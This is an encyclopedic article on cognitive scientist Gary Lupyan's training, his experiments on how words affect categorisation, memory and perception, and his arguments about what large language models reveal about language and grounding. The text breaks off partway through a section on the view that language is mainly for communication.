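# Gary Lupyan: career, research on language and thought, and work on language models

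## Who is Gary Lupyan, and how was he trained?

Gary Lupyan is a cognitive scientist and professor of psychology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He studies what language does for human thinking beyond letting people communicate. His experiments test whether words change how people sort objects into categories, what they remember and even what they see. People who follow artificial intelligence mostly know him for arguing publicly, since 2023, that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show how much can be learned from language.

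He discussed large language models at length in April 2023 on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, in *BI 164 Gary Lupyan*. The next year, at a summer school in Montreal, he asked in *What counts as understanding?* (Lupyan, 2024) whether an LLM's behaviour can show that it understands. In March 2026 he appeared on the podcast Many Minds (2026) with Mike Frank, a Stanford psychologist who studies how children learn language, to discuss what AI reveals about the human mind. He had published his first models, small neural networks that learned from language, in 2002 and 2003.

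### Education and posts

Lupyan received a BA in cognitive science from Cornell University in 2002. According to *Gary Lupyan, Ph.D*, his entry in the online academic family tree Neurotree, he worked there as a research assistant to Shimon Edelman and to Morten Christiansen, a psychologist who models language learning with neural networks. In *Gary Lupyan*, an interview about his early career, he told the Association for Psychological Science that his interest in the field began with evolution and that he wanted to know why humans are the only species with a natural capacity for language.

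In 2002 Lupyan moved to Pittsburgh to work as a research associate for James McClelland, one of the founders of neural-network modelling in psychology. He became McClelland's doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in 2003, took a master's degree in 2005 and finished his PhD in 2007. His dissertation, *The Label Feedback Hypothesis: Linguistic Effects on Visual Processing*, is named after the idea behind much of his later work, that learned words feed back on perception. He chose his own research questions from the start of graduate school, so he had to defend them to his committee as well as to outsiders. He told the Association for Psychological Science that this practice gave him confidence.

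Lupyan then held two postdoctoral posts, according to his curriculum vitae from about 2010. He spent 2007–08 back at Cornell with Michael Spivey, and 2008–10 at the University of Pennsylvania with Sharon Thompson-Schill, a cognitive neuroscientist, and Daniel Swingley, a developmental psychologist. In 2008 he was also a visiting scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in Nijmegen. He joined Wisconsin–Madison as an assistant professor in 2010. He is now a professor there, runs the Lupyan Lab and chairs the psychology department's group for perception, cognition and cognitive neuroscience.

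The American Psychological Association's division of experimental psychology gave Lupyan its New Investigator Award in 2008, and the Association for Psychological Science later named him a "Rising Star". He won a sabbatical fellowship from the James McKeen Cattell Fund for the academic year 2024–25. In a statement for the Association for Psychological Science's *Language and Memory Are in Focus for Latest Cattell Sabbatical Awards*, he said he planned to spend the autumn at the Santa Fe Institute, thinking and writing about language models, and the spring at the University of California, Berkeley. He also planned a new undergraduate course connecting AI to human psychology.

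### Connectionism and two early models

Lupyan told the Association for Psychological Science, "I owe much of my way of thinking to connectionism." Connectionism explains thinking with networks of simple units whose connections change in strength with experience, without built-in rules. Each unit passes activation to other units through these connections, whose strengths are called weights. To train a network, a modeller presents an input pattern, lets activation flow through to the output units and compares the result with the right answer. Backpropagation then works backwards from the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many thousands of these corrections, the network can often handle inputs that were not in its training.

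Christiansen and Dale, in *The Role of Learning and Development in Language Evolution*, describe such networks as "sloppy" statistical approximators and explain which patterns they learn easily. Frequent patterns are easy because every repetition strengthens the same weights. Rare patterns are also easy if they overlap with others. For example, learning any one of *sleep–slept*, *weep–wept* and *keep–kept* makes the other two easier to learn. Patterns that are both rare and unlike any others are hard. Both of Lupyan's early models depend on this interaction between frequency and regularity.

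He and Christiansen published the first in 2002. It was about how languages show who did what to whom. English relies on word order, so "the dog chased the cat" changes meaning when the nouns swap places. Turkish allows words to be reordered and marks each noun's role with an ending, a system called case. They trained networks on simplified versions of English, Italian, Turkish and Serbo-Croatian, then tested them on sentences in which either noun could have been the doer. At first the networks did best on Turkish. They soon did as well on English and Italian, but did worse on Serbo-Croatian, which has free word order and less regular case endings. Christiansen and Dale point out that children learning the four languages show a similar pattern.

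The networks were general sequence learners with no built-in grammar, but they still had more trouble learning some languages than others, much as children do. Lupyan and Christiansen took this as a sign that limits on learning, and not only an inborn grammar, might explain why some combinations of word order and case are common across the world and others rare. An earlier network model by another researcher had learned verb-first languages too well, since only about a tenth of the world's languages are verb-first. The new model fitted the real frequencies better because it included case. The Cognitive Science Society nominated the paper for its Marr Prize, which goes to the best student paper at its annual conference.

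The second model contributed to a long dispute over the English past tense. Steven Pinker and his collaborators held that speakers have a mental rule that adds *-ed* to a verb stem, and that they memorise the exceptions. McClelland and Patterson describe this rule as discrete and symbolic, part of an innate language module, and unaffected by the verb's sound, meaning or frequency. Connectionists replied that the exceptions are partly regular. About 59% of irregular English verbs have past tenses that end in *d* or *t*, as regular ones do, and forms such as *did*, *made*, *had* and *said* look like regular past tenses with a piece missing.

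Lupyan and McClelland, in *Did, Made, Had, Said* (2003), asked how a language could come to contain such forms. Their main network received the sounds of a verb, coded on 60 input units, and had to produce its meaning on 80 output units, with 200 hidden units in between. The vocabulary was 739 one-syllable verbs in the present and past tense. At the start every past tense was regular, so the network received *doed* instead of *did*. Common verbs appeared more often in training than rare ones.

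In an ordinary network only the weights change. Here the words changed too. Backpropagation also altered, a hundred times more slowly, the probability that each sound would occur in a given word. Two pressures worked on those sounds, which the paper expresses as a single cost:

cost = Phon + Error

Phon is the effort of producing and perceiving the word's sounds, and Error is the gap between the meaning the network recovers and the correct one. Dropping a sound lowers Phon but may raise Error. To balance the two, the modellers multiplied the speed of sound change by e^(−E), where E is the current error on that word. When E is large, this factor is close to zero, so a word's sounds could barely change until the network had learned to recover its meaning.

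The common verbs became irregular, while the rare ones stayed regular. Among the most frequent tenth of words, 22% of those whose stems already ended in *d* or *t* kept a fully regular past tense, compared with 20% in English. The network matched English less closely in other respects. For about half of the verbs that end in *d* or *t* and are irregular in English, it added another ending, as in *builded* and *standed*. It also produced no verbs like *bid*, which has the same form in both tenses, because it processed each word alone and had no sentence from which to infer the tense. When Lupyan and McClelland left four-fifths of the past tenses in their modern forms and regularised the rest, verbs such as *sing–sang* stayed irregular.

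The usual explanation for why irregular verbs are common ones is that people remember common forms and so preserve them. The model's results suggested an additional reason, which is that common words come under the most pressure to shrink because speakers say them most often. A single system, without a separate rule and list of exceptions, also produced regular, irregular and intermediate forms. But the modellers added the pressure for brevity by hand and left out most of the history of English, which never had a fully regular past tense. The simulation therefore shows that the two pressures are enough to create words like *made*, but historical linguists would have to determine whether they did.

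### Predicting the next word

Lupyan also names Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, as an influence. Elman's best-known experiment is a direct forerunner of the LLM. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) described a network that read one word at a time and had to predict the next. As a simple form of memory, the network copied the activations of its hidden units into a set of "context" units after each word, and these fed into the hidden units together with the following word.

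A computer program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. Elman joined them without breaks into a stream of 27,354 words. He coded each word as a row of 31 digits, all zeros except for a 1 in a position unique to that word. Nothing in the codes indicated that a cat is like a dog or that *smash* is a verb, so the network could learn about kinds of words only from their order.

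After six passes through the stream, the network could not predict the next word with certainty, since several words can follow any given beginning, but it had learned roughly how likely each one was. It averaged 0.916 on a measure where 1 means the predicted and true likelihoods have exactly the same proportions. Elman then recorded the hidden units' activations for every word, averaged them over all its contexts, and grouped the words by similarity. The words divided into verbs and nouns. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate things, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones into smaller groups that included food and breakable objects. When he replaced *man* with an unknown word, *zog*, and allowed no further learning, *zog* took the place of *man* in the grouping.

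The result calls for caution because the program that wrote the sentences chose its words by category, so the categories were there to recover. A colleague, Tony Plate, also warned Elman that averaging over contexts can group words of the same class even in an untrained network, and this seems to apply to *zog* too. However, the prediction scores do not depend on the averaging, and McClelland had found something similar with Elman's design. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a network of this design to predict the next symbol in strings from a small artificial grammar, and it could learn to recognise perfectly which strings the grammar allowed.

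Elman's network had no information about what its words referred to. It lacked grounding, the connection of words to perception and action, which some researchers consider necessary for meaning. McClelland joked that the task was like trying to learn a language by listening to the radio, a remark Elman included in a footnote.

An LLM learns through the same exercise, but with a far larger network and an enormous amount of text. It predicts the next word or word fragment, and its different design lets it draw directly on thousands of preceding words. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

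### The laboratory and its collaborators

Lupyan's own experiments have mostly been on people, but they draw on connectionist ideas. In Elman's network, a word had no fixed internal representation because the hidden units always reflected the preceding words too. Lupyan suspects that something similar is true of the brain. He told the Association for Psychological Science that psychological theories still assume largely static representations, and that he has aimed to show that using and hearing language changes them from moment to moment. The questions on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Gary Lupyan* page follow from this idea: whether language changes what people see, how it alters memories, and whether some ideas are unthinkable without it.

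In 2013, Lupyan and Emily Ward, then at Yale, tested whether hearing a word affects people's awareness of objects that are hard to see. He has also written with the philosopher Andy Clark about perception as a process of prediction and how words might affect it. On Brain Inspired, he pointed to Clark's writing on how people help themselves think by talking to themselves. He and Martin Zettersten, his doctoral student from 2013 to 2020, studied how having ready names for things affects the learning of new categories. In *How Language Programs the Mind* (2016), Lupyan and Benjamin Bergen contrast the months of rewards it takes to train a monkey to pick coconuts with what language can do for a human learner.

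Lupyan also studies why languages differ, mainly with Rick Dale, a cognitive scientist. In 2010 they compared the grammars of many languages with the size and spread of the populations that speak them. Lupyan has called the resulting paper the publication he is proudest of, although it lies outside his main interest. Marcus Perlman, a postdoctoral researcher in Lupyan's lab in 2014–15, worked with him on iconicity, the resemblance between the sound of a word and its meaning. Lupyan and Bill Thompson used computers to compare word meanings across languages, and later worked together on a paper about hidden differences in how people experience their own thoughts.

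Those hidden differences have become a research topic of their own, especially differences in inner speech, the voice that many people hear in their heads and some report hardly having. Kira Breeden, a current doctoral student, studies inner speech and how readers use context to work out the meaning of ambiguous or unfamiliar words. A July 2026 conference poster by Breeden, Lupyan and others compared how people and LLMs form categories on the spot.

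## What has he found about language and human thought?

Throughout his experiments on people, Lupyan investigates whether language only expresses thoughts or also helps to form them. In *Linguistically Modulated Perception and Cognition* (2012), he applies this question even to abilities that humans share with other animals, such as perception and memory.

Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), while English has only *blue*. In a well-known 2007 experiment by Winawer and colleagues, people saw a patch of blue and had to pick which of two others matched it exactly. Russian speakers took longer when the wrong answer had the same Russian name as the right one, but English speakers did not. Puzzlingly, this difference disappeared when the Russian speakers had to do a verbal task at the same time.

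The psychologist Lila Gleitman saw this as evidence that language does not influence thought. If a little distraction removes the difference, she argued, then the underlying thought and perception must be the same in both groups. Lupyan proposed the label-feedback hypothesis to explain how an effect of language could extend to vision and still be so easy to disrupt.

### The label-feedback hypothesis

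Suppose someone sees a wet greyhound with one ear up. The sight activates visual features in the brain, including the narrow head, wet coat and raised ear. Those features activate the name *dog*, even if the person says nothing, and the name sends activation back to the features. Because the person has learned the word from many different dogs, it has strong links to what most dogs have in common and weak links to wet coats. The feedback therefore strengthens the common features, and for a moment the brain represents this greyhound as a slightly more typical dog.

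Hearing someone say "dog" activates the name more strongly and so increases the effect, while rehearsing a string of numbers keeps language busy and reduces it. On this account, the Russian speakers' colour words alter their vision each time they look, unless language is busy with something else, rather than changing it permanently. Lupyan rejects the assumption behind Gleitman's argument, that verbal and non-verbal thinking are separate. If names normally take part in seeing, researchers can measure their contribution by removing them and observing how performance changes.

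Lupyan illustrated the idea with a small connectionist network. He trained it on two categories, arbitrarily called chairs and tables, until it could produce the name from an object's features and typical features from the name. When he cut the connections from the names, the network's internal representations of chairs and tables were closer together. When he supplied the names from outside, as if someone had spoken them, the representations were furthest apart. The names had the strongest effect on objects that were already typical.

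The hypothesis also predicts that when the representation of an object becomes more typical, it loses some of the object's particular details. In a memory experiment from 2008, people who had labelled pictures with the words "chair" and "table" were later worse at recognising those pictures. This happened with typical objects but not with unusual ones. Words seem to affect recognition even of shapes with an exact definition. In another experiment, all 18 participants correctly defined a triangle as a figure with three sides. After the cue "triangle" they recognised isosceles triangles faster than scalene ones, which have three unequal sides, but after the cue "three sides" they were equally fast with both.

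### Do names help people learn new categories?

If names make members of a category more alike in the mind, they should make new categories easier to learn. Lupyan, David Rakison and McClelland tested this in 2007. Participants imagined exploring another planet and had to learn which of 16 aliens to approach and which to avoid. One kind had a flatter base and a subtle ridge on its head, and the other had a rounder base and a smooth head. A bell or a buzz signaled whether each choice was right. Some participants then saw or heard the alien's name, "leebish" or "grecious", which was redundant because the bell or buzz had already given the answer.

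In the second experiment, 75 participants each went through the aliens nine times. One group read the names, one heard them and one got no names. For a fourth group, each alien moved up or down after the feedback to show where it lived, a cue as informative as a name. The two groups with names learned faster than the other two, and the location cue gave no significant advantage over having no cue, so an extra association was not enough to produce the benefit.

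The result has not held up well so far. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of ‘Language is not Just for Talking’*, repeated the second experiment online with 76 adults and found no sign that names sped up learning. The group that heard the names averaged 8.5 percentage points higher than the group that read them, but the readers scored slightly below the group with no names at all. Together, the two groups with names were only about 1.5 points ahead of the two without. The entry *Language is not Just for Talking* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt, a 2026 paper by Kaicher and colleagues, and classes it as failed.

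The question is still open. The online participants were 44 years old on average and did worse on the task overall than the original participants, who were students. Kaicher's 2025 analysis also treated the nine scores from each person as if they came from nine different people, which makes differences between the groups' averages look more certain than they are. This error also mixes ordinary differences between people into the test of learning speed, so that test could have missed a real effect.

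Names may also make some categories easier to learn and others harder. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* describes a computational model in which a name leads learners to expect certain similarities among a category's members. For example, a learner who expects things with the same name to share a shape will learn faster if shape matters and more slowly if texture does. Words may instead help by giving learners short rules to try. Lupyan and his colleagues tested this idea in *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023), a study of 97 children aged four to six, by varying how easy the features of new categories were to name. Easily named features helped the children learn. That benefit comes from words the children already knew, so it does not depend on whether new category names such as "leebish" help learning.

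### Can a word change what people see?

Lupyan's most disputed claim is that words affect seeing itself. In one of his experiments, people looked at a screen of 2s and 5s and pressed a button when a dot appeared next to a 5. Although they knew throughout the 45 minutes that only the 5s mattered, they responded faster on trials that began with a voice saying "five". This happened even when the numerals appeared for only a tenth of a second, too briefly for people to move their eyes. The advantage disappeared if more than about 1.6 seconds passed between the word and the numerals.

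In *Language Can Boost Otherwise Unseen Objects into Visual Awareness* (2013), Lupyan and Emily Ward showed participants a picture of a familiar object in one eye and rapidly changing patterns in the other. The patterns often keep people from noticing the picture. Before each trial, participants heard the name of the object, the name of a different object or an uninformative sound. They then reported whether they had seen anything. Hearing the right name made them better at detecting the picture, and hearing a wrong name made them worse.

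A word might simply make people more willing to say yes. To guard against this, Lupyan and Ward used a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often people say yes when there is a picture, the false-alarm rate is how often they say yes when there is none, and z converts each rate to a common scale. Someone who just says yes more often raises both rates, which leaves d′ roughly unchanged. Hearing the right name raised d′. Lupyan and Ward also used shapes that ranged from a circle to a square, and the benefit of hearing each word depended on how well the shape fitted it, a pattern that alertness alone would not produce.

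David Cox, a Harvard neuroscientist who considered the methods sound, wondered in National Geographic whether any hint would have worked as well, and whether a monkey would show the same effect after a preview of the picture. An earlier experiment gives a partial answer. In *Making the Invisible Visible* (2010), Lupyan and Spivey found that hearing a word helped people detect briefly shown objects, while a visual preview did not help in the same way. In 2015 Bastien Boutonnet and Lupyan compared words with natural sounds, such as "dog" with a bark. People recognised pictures faster after the word, and their brain activity differed within about a tenth of a second of the picture's appearance.

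Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl challenged this field in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), arguing that none of the many studies claiming that thought alters perception had shown it convincingly. In their view, some studies had instead measured people's judgments about what they saw, their memory, or their guesses about what the experimenter wanted. In others, people had only shifted their attention. Firestone and Scholl compared this to turning one's eyes, which changes what reaches the visual system but not how it works.

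In his reply, a commentary called *Not Even Wrong*, Lupyan welcomed the call for more rigour but rejected the conclusion. He also objected to dismissing an effect as "just" attention or "just" memory. In later work he argued that attention is often how knowledge changes perception. Someone who hears "chair" does not know where on the screen to look, so the word can help only by making the visual system more responsive to chair-like shapes, which he counts as a change in seeing.

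The d′ scores make it unlikely that people were simply biased towards saying yes, and the results with circles and squares suggest that words prepare people for particular shapes. Neither result shows whether the words draw attention to a shape or change how it looks. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether attention to shapes counts as part of perception. Nearly all of this evidence on spoken words comes from Lupyan and his collaborators, so independent replications would be valuable.

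### Thinking with less language

If language supports categorisation, people should categorise worse while using language for something else. Lupyan tested this in 2009 by asking 36 students to pick the odd one out of three things according to colour, size or theme. Given a potato, a balloon and a cake, for example, a student choosing by theme should pick the potato, because the other two belong at a party. Half of the students saw pictures and half saw words. During some trials they had to keep rehearsing a nine-digit number.

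With pictures, rehearsal raised errors from 6.8% to 14.9% and slowed correct answers by about 0.3 seconds. It slowed judgments of colour and size but did not reliably slow judgments of theme, and the pattern was the same with words. Lupyan argues that this happens because names help people isolate one property of an object, such as size, and ignore the rest. A patient known as L.E.W., who had lost much of his ability to name things, had the same selective difficulty.

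Another 33 students did the task while remembering the positions of dots, which did not significantly slow them. This suggests that the verbal task in particular caused the trouble. But Lupyan's planned test of whether rehearsing numbers was especially harmful to colour and size, compared with remembering dots, fell short of significance. Only a comparison he made afterwards supported that claim.

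Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) also tested the role of language in thought by comparing 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Their paper, *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, proposed the term *anendophasia* for a complete lack of inner speech. Adults who reported little inner speech remembered words less well and found it harder to judge whether words rhymed. However, the University of Copenhagen (2024), where Johanne Nedergaard works, reported that the two groups did equally well at switching between tasks and at telling very similar figures apart. Nedergaard suggested that people without an inner voice may have found other strategies, such as tapping a different finger for each task.

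The two groups did not differ on the similar figures, as they should have if label feedback, the influence of names on perception, occurred only when people heard the names in their heads. Names could still become active without the experience of an inner voice, but the experiment offers no direct evidence that they did.

Researchers dispute the name *anendophasia*. Lind, in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (2025), accepts that the differences between the groups are an original contribution but sees no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. Both sides cite studies that use experience sampling, in which people describe what was in their minds at random moments. In 2026 Russell Hurlburt, who developed that method, replied to them in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. He argued that anendophasia is a kind of experience, so researchers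 need faithful descriptions of it and cannot establish it the way they would validate a psychological test. The evidence that people differ in how much inner speech they report, and that this goes with verbal memory, is stronger than the evidence that some people have none.

### Why 798 can seem odd

A poll worker once sent a voter to the wrong precinct because the worker thought 798 was an odd number. According to the Election Law Blog, a news story about this mistake prompted Lupyan to test how well people apply simple rules. He published the results in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013). Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Will Have to Figure Out Which Triangles Are the ‘Trianglest’* reports that 1,117 adults in the United States and India took part in 13 versions of the experiments.

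Most answers were correct, but some people called 798 odd or refused to count scalene triangles as triangles. They made these errors even without time pressure and even when they could state the rule. A sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798, and these people were also more likely to see degrees in other categories with strict definitions. In one experiment, participants considered a contest open only to grandmothers, in which every entrant had the same chance of winning. *Even or odd* (Barncard, 2013) reports that they tended to think a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild.

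The errors are more common with some numbers than others, which carelessness would not explain. Lupyan argues that people never fully separate a rule from the thing they apply it to. The number 798 has two odd digits before its final 8, and its mental representation is closer to those of odd numbers than the representation of 400 is. A conventional computer program checks whether the number divides by two and ignores everything else. Lupyan concludes that the digital computer is a poor model for everyday thinking. He argues that the same sensitivity to detail makes people flexible in unfamiliar situations, where no one has given them a rule.

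In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, although they had agreed that a number is either odd or not. They concluded that such ratings reveal little about the concept itself. Lupyan's participants also put things in the wrong category, which makes this conclusion harder to maintain. Still, most people got most answers right, and many can correct a mistake by checking the last digit. Lupyan's experiments are therefore better evidence about how people usually apply rules than about whether they can grasp an exact rule.

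Independent work supports the idea that some numbers are harder to classify as odd or even. In *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account* (2018), Heubner, Cipora and colleagues played two-digit numbers to speakers of English, German and Polish, who had to decide whether each was odd or even. Their speed depended partly on whether the two digits matched (both odd or both even), even after the researchers allowed for the size of the number and how common its name is. People tend to be quicker with 48 than with 32. The pattern varied across the three languages, and slower answers alone do not show that anyone believes 32 is less even.

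### Do larger populations speak simpler languages?

Speakers may also shape their language. In *Language Structure Is Partly Determined by Social Structure*, a 2010 comparison of more than 2,000 languages, Lupyan and Dale found that languages with more speakers tended to have simpler word structure. They had fewer endings and other changes to words, and relied more on separate words, such as English *will* for the future. Lupyan and Dale suggested that widespread languages have more adult learners, who struggle with complicated endings and gradually drop them. Small communities pass their languages on mainly to children, who can cope with the endings and may benefit from the extra cues.

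Later studies have cast doubt on both the explanation and the pattern. Alexander Koplenig found in 2019 that word structure was related to the number of speakers but apparently not to the proportion of second-language speakers, which weakens an explanation based on adult learners. In *Societies of Strangers Do Not Speak Less Complex Languages* (2023), Olena Shcherbakova and colleagues used a newer database of grammar covering more than 1,000 languages. Related and neighbouring languages often resemble each other for historical reasons, so a few large families can create a worldwide correlation by chance. After accounting for this, the researchers found no tendency for larger populations to speak languages with simpler grammar, and they found a few weak correlations in the opposite direction.

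## How did he come to write about language models, and what does he think they show?

Before ChatGPT drew public attention to language models in late 2022, Lupyan was using much simpler programs to find out what information text contains. Elman's network had recovered word categories from artificial sentences. Lupyan turned to real text and to knowledge of what things look like, which seems to require sight.

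### What text reveals about the visible world

People blind from birth know a good deal about how animals look. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny of Johns Hopkins University asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour, Inverse reported. The two groups gave similar answers except on colour. Colours are easier to describe than shapes or textures, so this result would be odd if blind people learned how animals look from sighted people's descriptions. The researchers suggested that blind people infer appearance instead. For example, someone who knows that ostriches are birds and that birds have feathers can work out that ostriches have feathers.

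In their 2019 letter *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied that Kim's team had dismissed language too soon. Distributional semantics studies word meaning through the patterns in which words occur together in text. The letter used programs that learn by predicting which words surround a given word. They represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and words from similar contexts have similar vectors. These programs have no machinery for inference, but researchers can test what the programs have learned by measuring distances between vectors, for example whether *shark* is closer to *skin* or to *feathers*.

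The distances between animals correlated with both groups' judgments of shape, texture and colour, though the text carried much less information about colour than about shape. The vectors also predicted whether an animal had scales, skin, fur or feathers far more accurately than chance, and partly reflected which animals are related. So the text also contained the facts from which a blind person might infer an animal's appearance. Lewis and her colleagues ran a similar test on words such as *twinkle*, *flare* and *sparkle*. Blind and sighted people's judgments of the words' meanings correlated at 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The programs' output correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgments and 0.59 with sighted people's.

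In *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) answered that they had never meant to reject language as a source, but disagreed about how people use it. Blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the program on every dimension, and the program made mistakes that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. Blind people also tended to share knowledge that can be inferred (flamingos have feathers) but to lack knowledge that cannot (flamingos are pink).

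The goldfish error is good evidence that people do more than compare the contexts of words. But inference needs facts to start from. In *Seeing Through Language*, a 2024 conference abstract on the language that a blind child hears, Savic calls accounts based on inference circular because children must first learn those facts from language. The two explanations are also harder to separate in a more powerful model. Kim and her colleagues expected that text models would do better by making inferences, explicitly or implicitly, so an LLM that knows goldfish have scales may have learned this either way.

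Lupyan next took up colour, where the first programs had been weakest. van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, reanalysed ratings from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people, who had placed nine colour words on 17 scales such as cold–hot and unripe–ripe. They calculated each colour's position on a scale from word vectors:

position of *blue* = cos(*hot* − *cold*, *blue*)

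Subtracting the vector for *cold* from the vector for *hot* gives a direction in the space of meanings. The cosine between this direction and the vector for *blue* is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. With vectors trained on fiction, a rise of one standard deviation in this score went with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. Fiction may have predicted the ratings best because it describes characters turning blue with cold and green with jealousy. However, in a further experiment with 100 students, those who read more fiction did not match the fiction vectors more closely. The students may have shared too much culture for reading to make a difference, but how people acquire the associations remains unclear.

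Much of the information turned out to be indirect. In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) changed the training text and found that the programs relied on words that share neighbours, even if they do not occur together. For example, *green* and *unripe* can become linked because both appear before *tomatoes*. The vectors trained on fiction predicted people's associations better than GPT-4, a far larger model. Bedny's group, meanwhile, has extended its account from kinds of animals to causes. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Some objects, such as a book of fairy tales, have many colours for a reason, while others, such as an instruction manual, do not need them.

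### How much grounding is enough?

By his Brain Inspired interview in April 2023, Lupyan was "giddy" about LLMs, though frustrated that so much effort went into beating benchmarks. He recalled that in his student days, neural networks gave scientific insight but were toys that could not do anything useful. The useful programs were built from explicit rules, and he said he learned little from them, but by 2023 the useful ones were neural networks.

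He said that LLMs had shown him that language carries far more perceptual information than he had expected, including information about appearance and about moving through space. They also made him think that embodiment, having a body that senses and acts, was less central to understanding language than he had believed. In his view, the models show that this information can be learned from language, but not that people learn it that way, though he thinks they often do. He and Bedny both believe that blind people's visual knowledge comes from language, and he described their difference as one of emphasis, with Bedny stressing inference while he stresses learning from statistical patterns.

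A common objection is that LLMs succeed only because people with bodies wrote the text they were trained on. Lupyan called this "sterile", because children also learn from language produced by other people with bodies. His reply answers the claim that each learner needs a body. It does not show that a whole community could do without bodies, and he did not claim that it could. Later in the interview he said that models trained on one another's text, with no connection to anything else, would probably just reinforce existing biases. People avoid this because they keep having new experiences and telling each other about them.

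His main argument about grounding words in perception and action was to ask "how much grounding do you need?" He found it strange that a system with no grounding should have no meaning at all, while adding a little should make meaning appear everywhere. He also pointed out that much of ordinary language is abstract. In a widely used set of ratings, a word is concrete if a person could point to its meaning or act it out, and abstract if it takes other words to explain. When he and his colleagues informally tried deleting words from passages of text, removing the most concrete ones lost some details, but removing the most abstract ones left readers unable to tell what the passage was about.

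This is a strong argument against a sharp threshold for meaning. But a defender of grounding could accept that there is no such threshold and still hold that abstract words ultimately depend on concrete ones. Lupyan acknowledged that children's early words are mostly concrete, though he suspected this might be more because children use language to get what they want. He found it plausible that LLMs learn in the reverse order and could acquire grounding later.

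Evidence from the models has been mixed. In *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, a 2025 symposium by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, Anna Ivanova of Georgia Tech reported that the LLMs she had tested were consistently weaker on physical and spatial knowledge, but that text contained a surprising amount about social concepts. It is hard to settle the matter with newer models because many also learn from images. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* found a strong match between GPT-4's colour associations and people's, but attributed it to both language and colour information.

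Lupyan argued that LLMs make language look more special, not less, as the interviewer had suggested on the grounds that a machine can master it. He gave the example of programs that generate pictures from written requests. A fish riding a unicycle looks quite different from a horse riding one, and he doubted that a program could learn what the two have in common from pictures alone, without the word *ride* to put them in one category. He said the same of earlier programs that learned to recognise dogs in photographs. Their designers thought of them as purely visual, but the programs had learned which pictures to treat as alike from the label "dog".

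### Language as a compressed model of the world

He developed this idea with Zettersten and the philosopher Hunter Gentry. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026), they argue that learning language may be part of what makes a system intelligent, whereas AI researchers long treated language as a problem that a sufficiently intelligent machine would solve. Their September 2025 preprint makes the same argument and includes an annotated reading list that the published version leaves out.

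The argument begins with the idea that words are compact abstractions. Someone who sees nine apples could try to keep all nine in mind, or settle for a rough impression of how many there are. With the word *nine*, they can replace the scene with one symbol that they can remember exactly and use in further reasoning. The same word also applies to nine days or nine debts.

Words are also the work of many people. Few people, if any, could invent a system of number words on their own, but children learn one readily along with the rest of their language. The paper cites evidence from 2011 that people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities even when they live in a society that uses numbers. A vocabulary contains thousands of such ready-made abstractions, which speakers learn from others.

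To predict that *morning* often follows *good*, a network needs only to have learned which words tend to appear next to each other. To predict text about sharing nine apples among three children, it helps to have learned how the numbers are related. A powerful enough network that must predict all kinds of language will therefore come to represent much of what lies behind the text, including how things look and what causes what. Lupyan and his co-authors call the result a compressed model of the world, meaning the world as people experience it.

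In their view, LLMs also acquire abilities that many researchers had considered prerequisites for learning language. One is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Another is systematicity, which means that a system able to understand "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". But LLMs are trained on vastly more text than any person encounters, and the paper warns against drawing the analogy with human learning too strictly.

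If the argument is right, an AI trained without language should be able to acquire the kinds of intelligence that other animals have, but it should struggle with more distinctively human abilities, such as a sophisticated understanding of other minds, reasoning by analogy and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. To test this, researchers would have to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other material, using versions of the tasks that involve no words. The paper proposes this comparison but reports no results from it.

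Experiments on animals give some indirect evidence. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), pigeons can learn to recognise photographs that contain a person, which fits the prediction. The review also describes chimpanzees with no language training that could judge whether the things in one pair were related in the same way as the things in another. They did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee with language training. These animals are not a clear counterexample, because they had been trained to use tokens, which are symbols of a kind. Their success suggests that analogy may need symbols but not a full language. A test on AI would have to distinguish a need for symbols from a need for a full language, and rule out that the network without language failed only because its training was poorer in other ways.

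### Is language mainly for communication?

The opposing case comes largely from neuroscience. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that language lets people share thoughts that other parts of the mind produce. Their evidence centres on the language network, a set of brain areas that respond to hearing and reading language but not to most other demanding tasks. Researchers locate the network in each person by finding the areas that are more active for language than for a similar-looking or similar-sounding control, then observe those areas while the person does something else.

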